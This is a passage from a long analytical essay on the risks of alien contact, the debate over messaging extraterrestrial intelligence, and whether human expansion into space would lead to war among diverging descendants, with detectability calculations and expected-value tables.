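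Turchin also argues that aliens could harm humanity without hating it. He accepts the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined, and agrees that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. But he attributes this mainly to cooperation within ever larger societies, which doesn't show how they would treat outsiders. Even aliens who held all life sacred might find human customs repugnant and suppress them. He imagines them forcing humanity to redistribute its income, or cutting its population to 500 million to protect the planet. Michaud similarly writes that expanding powers have almost always spread their values, practices and institutions to other societies. This kind of influence could cross interstellar distances more easily than an army, because ideas can spread without ships.

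### What an analogy can support

*History* (2018), a chapter by the historian Steven Dick, begins with Michaud's remark that we can analyse the consequences of contact in only two ways, by analogy with ourselves and by probability based on human history. Michaud warns that analogies can turn into assumptions.

Kathryn Denning's *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) examines how scientists who search for alien signals use the human past. Denning, an anthropologist, observes that they tend to pick a single culture as a model, where anthropologists would compare many, and that they extrapolate more readily. Physical scientists can make bold guesses because experiments will correct them. Historians and anthropologists usually have no such test, so they build cautiously from the evidence and rarely treat one situation as predictive of another. Denning considers the two approaches complementary, but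 insists that a historical pattern is of little use elsewhere unless we understand the mechanisms and conditions that produced it.

Her example of runaway inference is the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 argued from dark spots on Jupiter to clouds, from clouds to rain, and so on through plants and animals to rational beings with houses, wars and astronomy. The Columbus comparison has fewer steps, but it also assumes that everything that happened between the strangers' arrival and their hosts' ruin would happen again. WIRED's *Q&A* (2012) reports Denning's complaint that people who talk about the future in space often invoke the past without understanding it well. Denning titled a 2013 chapter on the subject *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented*.

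In *Stranger danger*, John Hickman and Koby Boatright (2017) defend the pessimistic use of history. They report Denning's suggestion that people may eventually judge these encounters less harshly because they produced vibrant hybrid societies. Hickman and Boatright call this a "blithe reassurance" and reply that no Guanches (the original people of the Canary Islands) or Tasmanians are left to dispute it. They are wrong about Tasmania, where thousands of people are of Aboriginal descent, but the people who died before a hybrid society formed still gained nothing from it.

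Hickman and Boatright base their own case on a table of encounters between populations, sorted by how closely the species were related and whether both, one or neither had human-level intelligence. The encounters include Europeans with Native Americans, modern humans with Neanderthals, and rats with the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile. All of them ended badly for one side. But Hickman and Boatright admit that the table has no encounter between two intelligent, unrelated species. They add that all their examples come from Earth, where life may be unusually aggressive, and involved physical contact, whereas they expect first contact with aliens to be by radio.

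Because of this last difference, historians who advised NASA on the search for alien signals recommended using analogies as rough guides, not precise predictors. According to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, they also favored cases in which ideas passed between cultures over physical encounters. One such case is medieval Europe's recovery of Greek science through Arabic translations. It is a good model for receiving a signal from a distant civilization, but a poor one for what happens if two expanding frontiers meet.

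Scholars have no agreed test for choosing between such models. In *Astrobiology, History, and Society*, Douglas Vakoch gives the example of the astronomer William Herschel and the philosopher Hegel, who both reasoned by comparison with Earth. Herschel concluded that the Sun and Moon were inhabited, while Hegel concluded that they were not.

### How writers choose their cases

Hickman and Boatright's table is titled "Tragic Encounters", so it excludes peaceful contacts. Michaud chose Perry to show that contact can go well, and Hawking chose Columbus as a warning. The six cases above are no more representative. They are also not independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés. Even in a random sample, three conquests in six contacts would be statistically compatible with a true conquest rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

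Written records are also biased. Literate newcomers wrote most of the early accounts, and conquests produced far more documents than brief meetings to trade a few goods. Societies that disease or war destroyed quickly may have left no account at all, so the surviving record could either overstate or understate how often contact was destructive.

Nobody appears to have compiled a systematic dataset of first contacts. A 1961 report on the implications of space exploration by the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, claims that anthropological files contain "many examples" of societies that disintegrated after meeting unfamiliar ones, and that those that survived usually had to change their values and behaviour. The passage, quoted in *Xenology*, a textbook on extraterrestrial life, gives no count of either group. Turchin and his colleagues have built Seshat, a large database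 on past societies, and use it to test theories of how states grow. It could supply facts about the size and weapons of the societies involved, but someone would first have to list the contacts, including the uneventful ones.

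## Expert dispute: should Earth announce itself?

Anyone with access to a large radio dish can send a signal to another star, and several groups already have. Opponents of METI make several arguments besides the comparison with Columbus, and physics can settle some of them.

### What humanity has sent

The best-known message left the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico on 16 November 1974. The astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues wrote it as a string of 1,679 binary digits, according to *On this day in space! Nov. 16, 1974*. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, a listener can arrange the digits in 73 rows of 23 to see a picture that includes DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. The broadcast lasted less than three minutes and was aimed at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. By November 2026 the message will have travelled 52 light-years.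 The astronomer Donald Campbell called it "strictly a symbolic event", according to Hindustan Times' *Over 50 years ago today, US tried to communicate with extraterrestrials*, though some people worried at the time that it would attract hostile aliens.

Later senders chose nearer stars.

| Message | Sent | Target | Distance (light-years) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | M13 star cluster | 25,000 | About the year 27,000 |
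| Message to Altair | 1983 | Altair | 17 | 2000 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | Four stars | 52–69 | 2051–2068 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | Six stars | 46–68 | 2047–2069 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | Five stars | 32–46 | 2036–2049 |
| A Message From Earth | 2008 | Gliese 581 | 20 | 2029 |
| RuBisCo Stars | 2009 | Three stars | 13–30 | 2022–2039 |
| Sónar Calling | 2017 and 2018 | Luyten's Star | 12 | 2030 |

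The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev, who coined the term METI in 2006, helped organize the Cosmic Calls from a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* says they contained a primer in mathematics and physics, sent three times at 100 bits a second, and messages from the public, sent once at 2,000 bits a second. Russian teenagers chose the contents of the Teen Age Message, which included a live concert on the theremin, an electronic instrument. Other senders have beamed a Beatles song and an advertisement for crisps into space.

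Of the stars that have been sent messages, only Altair could already have had a reply reach Earth. It could have arrived as early as 2017, but Japanese astronomers listened for an hour in August 2023 and heard nothing. The next chance of a reply is in late 2034, from Teegarden's Star, one of the three targets of the 2009 message.

Some proposed messages have not been sent. In 2015 the Breakthrough Initiatives, a privately funded research programme, offered a million dollars for the best message but promised not to send one before a wide debate about the risks. *A Beacon in the Galaxy* (2022), by Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues, proposed an updated Arecibo message. Its contents include basic mathematics, DNA and Earth's location, according to Sibnet's Russian article *Ученые подготовили сообщение для контакта с инопланетянами*. The team suggested sending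 it towards the centre of the Milky Way from the Allen Telescope Array in California or China's 500-metre dish, either of which would need new equipment to transmit. In May 2025 the European Space Agency beamed *The Blue Danube* towards Voyager 1, but that was an anniversary celebration and was not aimed at a star.

### How far away Earth is detectable

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a copy of present-day Earth could detect the real one. For radio they assumed a receiver like SKA-Mid, a large array of dishes under construction in South Africa, which watches for an hour and needs a signal five times stronger than the noise. The range is

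d = √(E / 4πkS) × (t/B)^¼,

where k is the required ratio of signal to noise, S is the receiver's noise, t is the observing time and B is the range of frequencies over which the signal is spread. E is the effective power, meaning the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it shone in every direction. Arecibo's radar, which astronomers used to study planets and asteroids, had a transmitter of about a megawatt but an effective power of 20 trillion watts, because its dish concentrated the beam.

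Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues had made a similar comparison in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) for a larger receiver, with a square kilometre of collecting area. The table combines the two comparisons.

| Signal | Range for an array like SKA-Mid (light-years) | Range for a 1 km² array (light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo's planetary radar | 12,000 | 200,000 |
| NASA's commands to distant spacecraft | 65 | Not given |
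| Main carrier wave of one television station | Not given | 50 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 | 0.03 |
| Steady tone from the Evpatoria dish | Not given | 20,000 |

The figures for mobile phones differ so much partly because Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate how far away a listener could pick out each bit of data, while Sheikh and colleagues let the listener average the signal over an hour, which can reveal a signal but not its contents. On either figure, a listener at Proxima Centauri with equipment like ours could barely detect our phones, if at all.

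The 65-light-year range for spacecraft commands looks far too low. Sheikh and colleagues assume an effective power of 965 million watts for a 400-kilowatt transmitter on a 70-metre dish, but that figure would be right for a dish about three metres wide. A 70-metre dish at that frequency should reach about 600 billion watts, which gives a range of about 2,000 light-years in their formula. These beams are also sent much more often than radar, because engineers talk to spacecraft every day.

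All of these are ranges that the signals will reach eventually. So far, even the earliest have travelled only about 130 light-years.

A deliberate message differs from this leakage in three ways. First, its power is less concentrated. A radar tone occupies about a hundredth of a hertz, but a message has to vary to carry information, which spreads its power over more frequencies and makes it fainter at each one. The Arecibo message covered about 10 hertz and lasted 169 seconds. By Sheikh and colleagues' formula, an array like SKA-Mid could detect it only within about 1,000 light-years, although the SETI Institute says that a receiver the size of Arecibo's could detect it almost anywhere in the galaxy. A listener at M13 would need dishes with a total area of about 20 square kilometres.

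The same formula gives a range of about 460 light-years for a message sent from Evpatoria at 100 bits a second, well beyond the Cosmic Calls' targets. Lone Signal, a 2013 project that sold messages to the public, targeted a star 17.6 light-years away, but Haqq-Misra and colleagues put its range at 1.5 light-years.

Direction matters more, because a message is aimed at a chosen star. By contrast, Arecibo's radar beam covered about a hundred-millionth of the sky, so with roughly two million stars within 500 light-years, it had only about a 2% chance of pointing at one of them at any moment. Sending a signal as bright as Arecibo's in every direction would take 20 trillion watts, slightly more than humanity's average power use in 2025.

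The greatest weakness of past messages is how little they were repeated. If a civilization checks the Sun for one hour each year, its chance of catching a three-minute broadcast is about one in 8,000. Television and telephone networks, by contrast, transmit continuously. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that a serious beacon would have to run for hundreds or thousands of years, and that any listeners are much more likely to have noticed our leaked signals than our messages.

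### Does a message add any risk?

Supporters of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) say that it does not increase the risk to Earth, because Earth is already detectable. Douglas Vakoch, who founded the organization METI International in 2015, argues that a civilization able to travel here and harm us could also pick up our ordinary transmissions. In 2017 his group helped to send a message to Luyten's Star, 12.4 light-years away. Dan Werthimer, who searches for alien signals at Berkeley, told New Scientist that this was "like shouting in a forest before you know if there are tigers". Digital Trends reports both this comment and the reply that there was "no increased risk".

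The numbers support Vakoch on civilizations much more advanced than ours. A listener at Luyten's Star would need about ten times SKA-Mid's collecting area to detect our mobile phones. At 1,000 light-years, once the signals had travelled that far, it would need about 2,000 square kilometres, a square 45 kilometres on each side. Building that would be a small project for a civilization that can launch a one-tonne projectile at 90% of light speed. Such a civilization could also look for us in other ways. Vidal and colleagues describe a telescope, placed at least 547 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, that would use the Sun's gravity as a lens. It could map a planet around another star in patches 224 kilometres wide, and cities would show up as warm spots.

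The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin, one of METI's main opponents, answers that leakage is much harder to detect than supporters claim. He is right about listeners with technology like ours, which around the target stars could detect an Evpatoria message but not phone networks. Haqq-Misra and colleagues rank METI below leakage mainly because they count radar, which rarely points at any particular star. But a listener with technology like ours could not attack Earth now, though it might be able to by the time it acted on the message.

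That leaves civilizations that could find us but have not looked. A powerful one might overlook our faint phone traffic but notice a repeated signal aimed at it. Nobody can estimate how many such civilizations there are. Haqq-Misra and colleagues include a term for the share of civilizations that keep suitable telescopes running, but do not assign it a value.

Aliens could also draw conclusions about the senders of a message. *Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (2025), which discusses how to respond to an alien object in the solar system, warns that speaking first may suggest distress, weakness or naivety, and recommends doing so only when humanity's existence is threatened. Korhonen considers messaging relatively low-risk because a fearful civilization would have to suspect that the message was a trap.

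If powerful neighbours already know about Earth, a message needs some purpose other than revealing it. Vakoch argues that it would show a wish to talk, which others may be waiting for. This argument is consistent, but it implies that a message could change a neighbour's behaviour, so supporters cannot also assume that the behaviour would not change for the worse.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 2015 a group of scientists and technologists, including Elon Musk, published a statement against sending messages before a worldwide discussion. They argued that nobody can know whether another civilization would be friendly. A sender cannot recall a signal, and an attack might end human history.

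Opponents add that any civilization that hears us is likely to be older than ours, since radio is so new on Earth. A large head start would make a hostile neighbour more dangerous, but it would also make the neighbour less likely to need a message to find us. The opponents' point about age therefore weakens their argument that a message would expose us.

Supporters reply that harm across such distances is unlikely and that silence may be dangerous too. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* raises the possibility that isolation could doom humanity to extinction if others could have helped. But distance weakens the hope of help as much as the fear of attack. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if the galaxy has 10,000 civilizations, as Drake estimated, the nearest is about 2,500 light-years away. Advice would arrive 5,000 years after we sent a message, and a projectile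 traveling at 90% of light speed would arrive about 300 years later. Neither would affect anyone alive today, but the projectile would still kill the people living on Earth when it arrived.

The risk also grows with the number of civilizations that receive the message. If one civilization in 100 is hostile, a message that reaches a single civilization has a 1% chance of reaching a hostile one, and a message that reaches 100 has a 63% chance. A beam towards the crowded centre of the galaxy would pass many more stars than one aimed at Luyten's Star, so it would be more likely to get an answer but also more likely to reach a hostile civilization.

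### Who may speak for Earth

The 2015 statement also objects to letting a few people with access to a powerful transmitter decide for everyone. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, wants governments to regulate METI by law. He also disputes that METI is science, because the senders will rarely live to see a result.

Supporters answer that nobody asked the world's permission for television or radar, and that worldwide agreement on anything is so rare that requiring it would amount to a permanent ban. The comparison with television and radar is weak, because radar finds asteroids that might hit Earth and television is useful even if no other civilization receives it, while a message is meant to cause contact, which is what people disagree about. The rarity of worldwide agreement is a stronger argument, but it is an argument against requiring unanimity, not against consultation.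 An exchange with any of the Cosmic Calls' first four targets would take more than a century, so waiting ten years for a debate would lose little.

### If everyone listens and nobody speaks

Zaitsev's main argument rested on what he called the SETI paradox. If every civilization decides that transmitting is too dangerous, all of them search and none finds anything. He reasoned that anyone who wants the search to succeed should be willing to transmit.

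Astronomers might still detect civilizations that send no messages, because they also look for radar, waste heat and industrial gases in the air of distant planets, which a civilization can produce without wanting to be found. Opponents of transmitting also think that the newest and weakest civilization has the least reason to transmit first, and that it would have no reason to regret listening instead.

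Whether Earth's choice bears on the choices of other civilizations depends on the dispute about decision theory described earlier. Under evidential decision theory, our silence would be a sign that similar civilizations stay silent too, which strengthens Zaitsev's argument, but under causal decision theory we may as well let others speak first.

### Attempts to weigh it

Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to put the whole question into one equation. They write the value of METI as

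U = p × M × Λ + G − C,

where p is the probability that somebody detects the signal and M is the average value of their response, positive or negative. G is the benefit of the project even if nobody answers, such as public interest in science, and C is its cost. Λ is a switch, equal to 1 if civilizations last long enough for contact and 0 if they do not. A second equation gives the value of ordinary radio in the same way. They then decline to fill in p or M, because nobody has observed another civilization.

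They still argue that ordinary radio is so useful that humanity will not give it up over a risk it cannot measure. If so, messages harder to detect than our radio leakage add little danger and can continue for their other benefits. This argument does not cover a powerful, lasting beacon, whose value they consider very difficult to assess.

The equation helps to explain why neither side persuades the other. Suppose one civilization in 100 is hostile and all the others are helpful. Contact is then worth seeking only if the harm from a hostile one is less than 99 times the benefit from a helpful one. If the harm is extinction, even tiny probabilities matter. At today's population, a project that raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion would cause about eight deaths on average. Supporters can reply that the true increase may be a million times smaller, and nobody can measure it to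 find out who is right.

In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman sorted contact scenarios into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones instead of assigning probabilities. The harmful scenarios include selfish aliens who want what we have, accidents such as the spread of a disease, and unselfish aliens who destroy humanity because it threatens other life. They complained that earlier writers had each assumed the one scenario that matched their own hopes or fears. Listing many scenarios corrects that habit, but without probabilities the list can't be used to decide whether to transmit.

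*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues that the outcome of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) is undecidable in the mathematical sense, like the question of whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. If so, a ban on transmitting until more is known might never end. The comparison does not establish this, because although no single method can settle the question for every program, programmers can often settle it for a particular one. Astronomers might likewise learn a good deal about a particular neighbouring civilization. The paper offers three policies: assume contact would be harmful and stay silent, assume it would be beneficial and transmit, or search and transmit until one of them succeeds.

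### The rules

No international law governs messages to the stars. The nearest thing to a code is a voluntary set of principles from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body whose SETI committee adopted the first version in 1989. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) give its history in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. The committee drafted a separate declaration on sending communications in 1995 and presented both documents to the United Nations committee on outer space in 2000. A shorter version of the principles followed in 2010, and a group began revising it in 2022.

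The most disputed clause concerned replies to a detected signal. The group's draft of October 2024 was stricter than the 2010 rule, its draft of August 2025 was milder, and in September 2025 it returned to a plain request not to reply before international consultation. That request remains in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. Under the declaration, scientists who detect a signal should not reply until consultations have taken place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. The procedure for these consultations does not exist yet and is left to a separate agreement.

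In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls this a consensus and says that the revision involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues report that more than 350 people were invited to comment in August 2025 and that 30 submitted the main form. Over 70% of those who rated the draft gave it at least eight out of ten. They rated the whole document, so the scores don't measure their views on messaging specifically.

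The press release also says that the decision to answer a signal belongs to all of humanity. Opponents of METI say the same about the decision to send one, but a footnote to the declaration excludes messages sent before any detection as a "separate and distinct subject". METI International could therefore send another message to Luyten's Star without departing from the principles, but replying to an answer would go against them.

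## International relations theory: would expansion set our own descendants at war?

A ban on sending messages would not protect humanity from civilizations it founded itself. Torres (2018) argues in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* that the descendants of settlers would become strangers to one another and find war extremely hard to avoid. The essay appeared in Nautilus and draws on Torres's longer paper, *Space colonization and suffering risks*.

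Torres responds to Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that people should maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome for civilization, because the future could hold an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Torres prefers the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Torres's argument

Torres assumes that no other species can settle the universe, so the only possible enemies are branches of humanity. The argument has five steps.

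1. Settlers diverge. Natural selection works differently on each world, and people who redesign their own bodies and brains will change much faster. Their languages, religions and governments drift apart as well.
2. Divergence destroys trust. Very different species struggle to read each other's intentions. One may even doubt that another is conscious, and so see nothing wrong with harming it.
3. Distance rules out a common government. News of a war at the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away, would take 20 years to reach Earth. A force travelling at a quarter of light speed would arrive 82 years after that.
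4. Without a government, fear grows. International relations theorists call this the security dilemma: one side arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. This can lead to the Hobbesian trap.
5. Deterrence fails. With perhaps billions of species in space, a victim could not tell who had attacked it, and new weapons have often arrived before any defence against them.

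Torres concludes that settling space would probably produce lasting fear, war and suffering on an astronomical scale. Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, quotes Torres's advice on when to start settling: "the longer the delay, the better."

Danaher points out that these steps show only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, while Torres sometimes seems to claim that such a war is likely. The weaker claim is enough under maximin, which ignores probabilities, but Danaher objects that the same reasoning would forbid many ordinary activities. He adds that people who act on remote but terrible possibilities are the ones most likely to strike first.

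To show that war is likely, Torres would need to give more support for the second and fourth steps. The six historical contacts described earlier showed no simple link between cultural distance and violence. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Both conditions may hold between neighbouring stars, where a fast probe looks like a weapon, but Millidge's analysis suggests that attackers do not have the advantage between galaxies.

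Danaher also thinks isolation might make the Hobbesian trap less likely, since the trap usually arises between rivals for the same scarce resources. He asks why a colony should care what its neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This is a good answer to the idea that difference alone causes war, but it is weaker against step four, because a colony that needs nothing from its neighbours could still fear their weapons.

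Torres considers two theories of how states keep the peace without a world government. One holds that democracies rarely fight each other, and the other that trading partners rarely do. Torres objects that nobody can guarantee colonies will be democracies or will trade. This is true, but it again shows only that war is possible. Trade in goods between stars would probably be small, so democracy looks more useful than trade for keeping the peace, if colonies could verify how their neighbours governed themselves.

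### Deudney and Kovic

Torres took inspiration from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* came out in 2020. Deudney is mainly concerned with settlement inside the solar system, where distance offers much less protection because weapons could reach their targets within months or years. Gottlieb's limit of about six light-months for a single government easily includes the whole planetary system, so Torres's third step does not apply there.

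Gottlieb lists six dangers that Deudney sees in expansion:

- Space offers new opportunities for war.
- Technology for deflecting asteroids can also aim them at Earth.
- Colonies may drop legal restraints on dangerous technology.
- Tyranny becomes more likely.
- Humanity splits into alien species and cultures.
- Settlers develop hazardous technologies that nobody has foreseen.

The fourth danger separates Deudney from Torres, who would accept a powerful common government to prevent war. Deudney fears such a government as well as the lack of one. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he wants humanity to forgo colonies and pursue more limited space policies that address problems on Earth. Boston Review's *Dark Skies* praises this programme of rules and restraints as "unapologetically boring".

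Gottlieb doubts several of the six dangers. He argues that more bases in space would also help defenders, because deflection missions could start from many places and reach a threatening asteroid sooner. Deudney would therefore have to show that settlement raises the total risk from natural and deliberate impacts. Gottlieb also sees no reason why colonists would relax controls on superintelligent AI, since it would threaten them wherever they lived. He takes the danger from war and divergence more seriously, saying there "really may be an issue here".

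Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, disagrees with both Torres and Deudney about what to do. He considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but thinks it worthwhile only if people first reduce its risks. He describes four kinds of conflict: colonies that fight for independence, extremist groups that found colonies to escape Earth's moral standards, wars between colonies whose cultures have drifted apart, and attacks by hostile aliens.

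The first kind could happen without new species or light lag. A colony on Mars could rebel as soon as it could support itself, and Kovic expects new weapons to make such a war far deadlier than earlier wars of independence. He wants governments to agree on rules for space before there are colonies to fight over, but he sees almost no progress in recent decades. The main agreement is still the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

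### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković calls Torres's paper the best argument against settlement but rejects most of it.

Ćirković's first objection is that Torres assumes that minds in the far future will have the motives of biological humans. Aggression, territoriality and favouring one's relatives evolved by natural selection, and Ćirković argues that minds living as software would no longer be subject to it. They could copy themselves easily and would have no genes to pass on, so he expects them to be more peaceful than we are.

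This assumes much of what is in dispute. Self-copying programs still multiply at different rates, and Hanson expects artificial life to make natural selection much faster. Ćirković himself relies on selection later in the paper, when he argues that an AI with the goal of building spaceships would quickly defeat one with the goal of making paperclips, and so leave more descendants. War also does not require aggression. In the earlier example of the Hobbesian trap, 88% of civilizations preferred peace, but all of them attacked.

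Ćirković makes a stronger case against the weapons Torres imagines, some of which could destroy whole galaxies. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in more than 3,000 Suns if all their mass became energy. A Type III civilization would need nearly half a million years to produce that much. But Torres's argument does not depend on such weapons. A few projectiles close to light speed could devastate a young colony, and fear of them would be enough to start a war.

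Ćirković also argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supplies and concentrating forces, and he thinks a large technical gap between two branches of humanity is very unlikely. Together these points are a strong argument against invasion, but an attacker that only wants to destroy a neighbour needs no supply line. The advantage he describes is plausible for well-prepared defenders whose habitats keep moving, but much less so for people living on planets around neighbouring stars. He admits that nobody has done a serious strategic study of the subject.

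He makes a better case that plunder would not be worthwhile. Interstellar travel takes a lot of resources, and desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Even if settlers had taken 99% of the Milky Way's stars, about 2.5 billion would remain undefended. This largely removes greed, but not fear, as a motive for long-distance raids.

Wars over belief are harder to dismiss. Ćirković expects zealots to spread their ideas by radio or self-copying software, since this takes far fewer resources than sending an army. That would suit a movement that wanted converts, but not one of Torres's examples, a colony that wants to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

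Ćirković accuses Torres of treating every kind of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and he compares the delays of years or decades between nearby stars with those in ancient empires. His objection holds for Mars, but the comparison with empires fails. Kohler, whose study of empires is the basis for Gottlieb's limit, concluded that governments need messages to arrive within about three months and armies within about six months. Even a ship that could travel 50% faster than light would take almost three years to reach Proxima Centauri. Longer lives might make rulers more patient, but a rebellion could still be over before their troops arrived.

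Another objection, from Ćirković, is that if differences between groups inevitably lead to war, Torres should also want to prevent those differences on Earth, where people will be able to redesign their minds too. Enemies on Earth are much easier to reach. Ćirković finds the idea of preventing such differences repugnant, and argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

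Torres has a partial answer, because diverse people on Earth can share a government and distant settlements cannot. The objection therefore shows how much depends on that government, but not that the argument against settling other stars is inconsistent. If the government failed, very different groups would live within easy reach of each other's weapons. If it succeeded by suppressing differences, people would lose freedoms, a loss Torres considers minor.

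Finally, Ćirković argues that staying home would leave the universe to other species. If Torres is right that expanding factions fight, one of them could easily exterminate or enslave a humanity confined to Earth. If Torres is wrong, humanity would have given up a peaceful future for nothing. Torres sets this problem aside by assuming that no such species exists, which Ćirković considers a strange assumption to stake humanity's future on. His point is a strong argument against never expanding but a weaker one against delay, because the nearest rivals in Hanson and colleagues' model are hundreds of millions of years away.

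### Protection from extinction against the risk of suffering

Ćirković's main reason for expansion is that a single planet is fragile. Gottlieb asks whether settlements would be independent, meaning that a disaster in one need not cause a disaster in the others. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of dying in a local disaster, and there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. With one settlement, the risk of extinction per century is 10.9%. With three, it is 1.1%, and further settlements hardly reduce it because the shared risk remains. Gottlieb follows the philosopher Toby Ord in naming a hostile AI as a disaster that would probably reach every settlement.

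Settlement creates a shared risk of war between the settlements. In this example, expansion still makes extinction less likely if the chance of a war that kills everyone in all three is below about 10% per century. Torres and Ćirković disagree about whether the real chance is above or below such a limit, and neither estimates it.

Survival is only worth having if the future is good. Gottlieb adopts a method from the researcher David Althaus, who compares two ratios. The first is how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for each unit of suffering. To find it, Althaus suggests imagining a new world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia. If she would create this world only with at least 1,000 people in the utopia, her ratio is roughly ten to one. The second is how much happiness she expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering. If the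 second ratio is higher, the future has positive expected value.

Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving if it stays on Earth and an 80% chance if it settles space. A surviving Earth would have 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and a settled future of the same size would have 5 units of suffering because of its wars. The table gives the expected value of each option.

| Happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering | Stay on Earth | Settle space, same population | Settle space, 1,000 times the population |
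|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 60 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 40 | 40,000 |
| 15 | 28 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 20 | −20 | −20,000 |

With equal populations, people should stay on Earth if their ratio is above 12.5. With a thousand times the population, the limit rises to almost 20, where the settled future becomes worse than nothing. So if space can support vastly more people, the better odds of survival matter much less than whether life there is good on balance.

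Gottlieb is cautiously optimistic about that. He argues that much suffering is a by-product of people getting what they want cheaply, as in factory farming, and that technology can remove it. Colonists could hardly raise cattle in space, so they would have a reason to perfect meat grown without animals. But this argument does not cover suffering inflicted on purpose or out of fear, which is the kind Torres predicts.

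Gottlieb applies the same test to a scenario from Kovic. In it, ten billion people live on Earth much as they do today, two billion on Venus have chronic lung disease after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars are even sicker. Gottlieb says that if the lives on Venus and Mars are still worth living, this future is better than one with Earth alone according to most moral theories. He favors settlement, though without much confidence.

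### The price of preventing divergence

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson considers what it would take to prevent divergence. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organizations have kept growing and most people want larger governments to solve large problems. That government would limit population growth, economic competition and changes in human values. Independent colonies could ignore these limits and eventually outcompete the home system, so the government would want to ban colonies or control them tightly.

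Controlling our descendants from a distance is very difficult, so the remaining option is to ban expansion. But a single group that escapes and keeps expanding can defeat the ban. If the chance of an escape is 1% per century, a ban has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be no more than about one in 14,000 per century.

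Better technology makes escape easier. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-tonne fission rocket at half the speed of light would take as much energy as humanity uses in about nine months at the 2025 rate, which nobody could hide. A Type II civilization produces that much energy in about a microsecond. Slower probes need far less energy, so a government would have to watch small launches too.

Hanson predicts a long struggle between authorities who enforce the ban and rebels who want to leave, which he thinks could be the great ideological divide of the future. His forecast of a world government is speculative, and his only example of a lasting ban is a hypothetical one, by aliens who might be behind some UFO sightings. But his reasoning exposes a gap in Torres's advice. Delay would keep the conflict between people with incompatible values inside the solar system, where both sides are within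 range of each other and the winner could govern everyone, which is the tyranny Deudney fears.

Some proposals are less restrictive. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues that humanity should not begin any settlement it effectively cannot reverse until it has demonstrated reliable safeguards against suffering. His examples include self-replicating probes, independent colonies that can expand further, and microbes sent to seed life around other stars. Bases that depend on Earth would presumably still be allowed. The ban could end once the safeguards existed, so it would not have to last a million years. However, those who wanted to leave and those who wanted to stop them would have to agree on what counts as a demonstration, and nobody can test a safeguard over the thousands of years it would have to work.

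## Expected value of expansion when others would use the same resources

Torres's case against settling other stars assumes that no other species would settle them. Without that assumption, staying home may leave distant galaxies to a replacement civilization, meaning whoever would use a region's resources if humanity's descendants did not. Someone who expects human expansion to cause great suffering would then need to compare that suffering with what the replacement would cause.

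### The calculation

Count everything that humanity's descendants could eventually reach as one unit of resources. Let u be the value they would create by using all of it, p the share that others would take if humanity stayed at home, and w the value that others would create per unit. Expansion also brings expected losses L from war and threats. The value of expanding is

V = (1 − p)u + p(u − w) − L.

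The term (1 − p)u is the value gained from resources that would otherwise go unused, and p(u − w) is the difference in value between humanity's use of the rest and a replacement civilization's. The formula simplifies to V = u − pw − L.

Suppose u is 1, w is 0.5 and p is 60%. Expansion gains 0.4 from resources that would otherwise go unused and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from those others would use, so it is worth 0.7 before losses. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, since nobody has measured any of the inputs.

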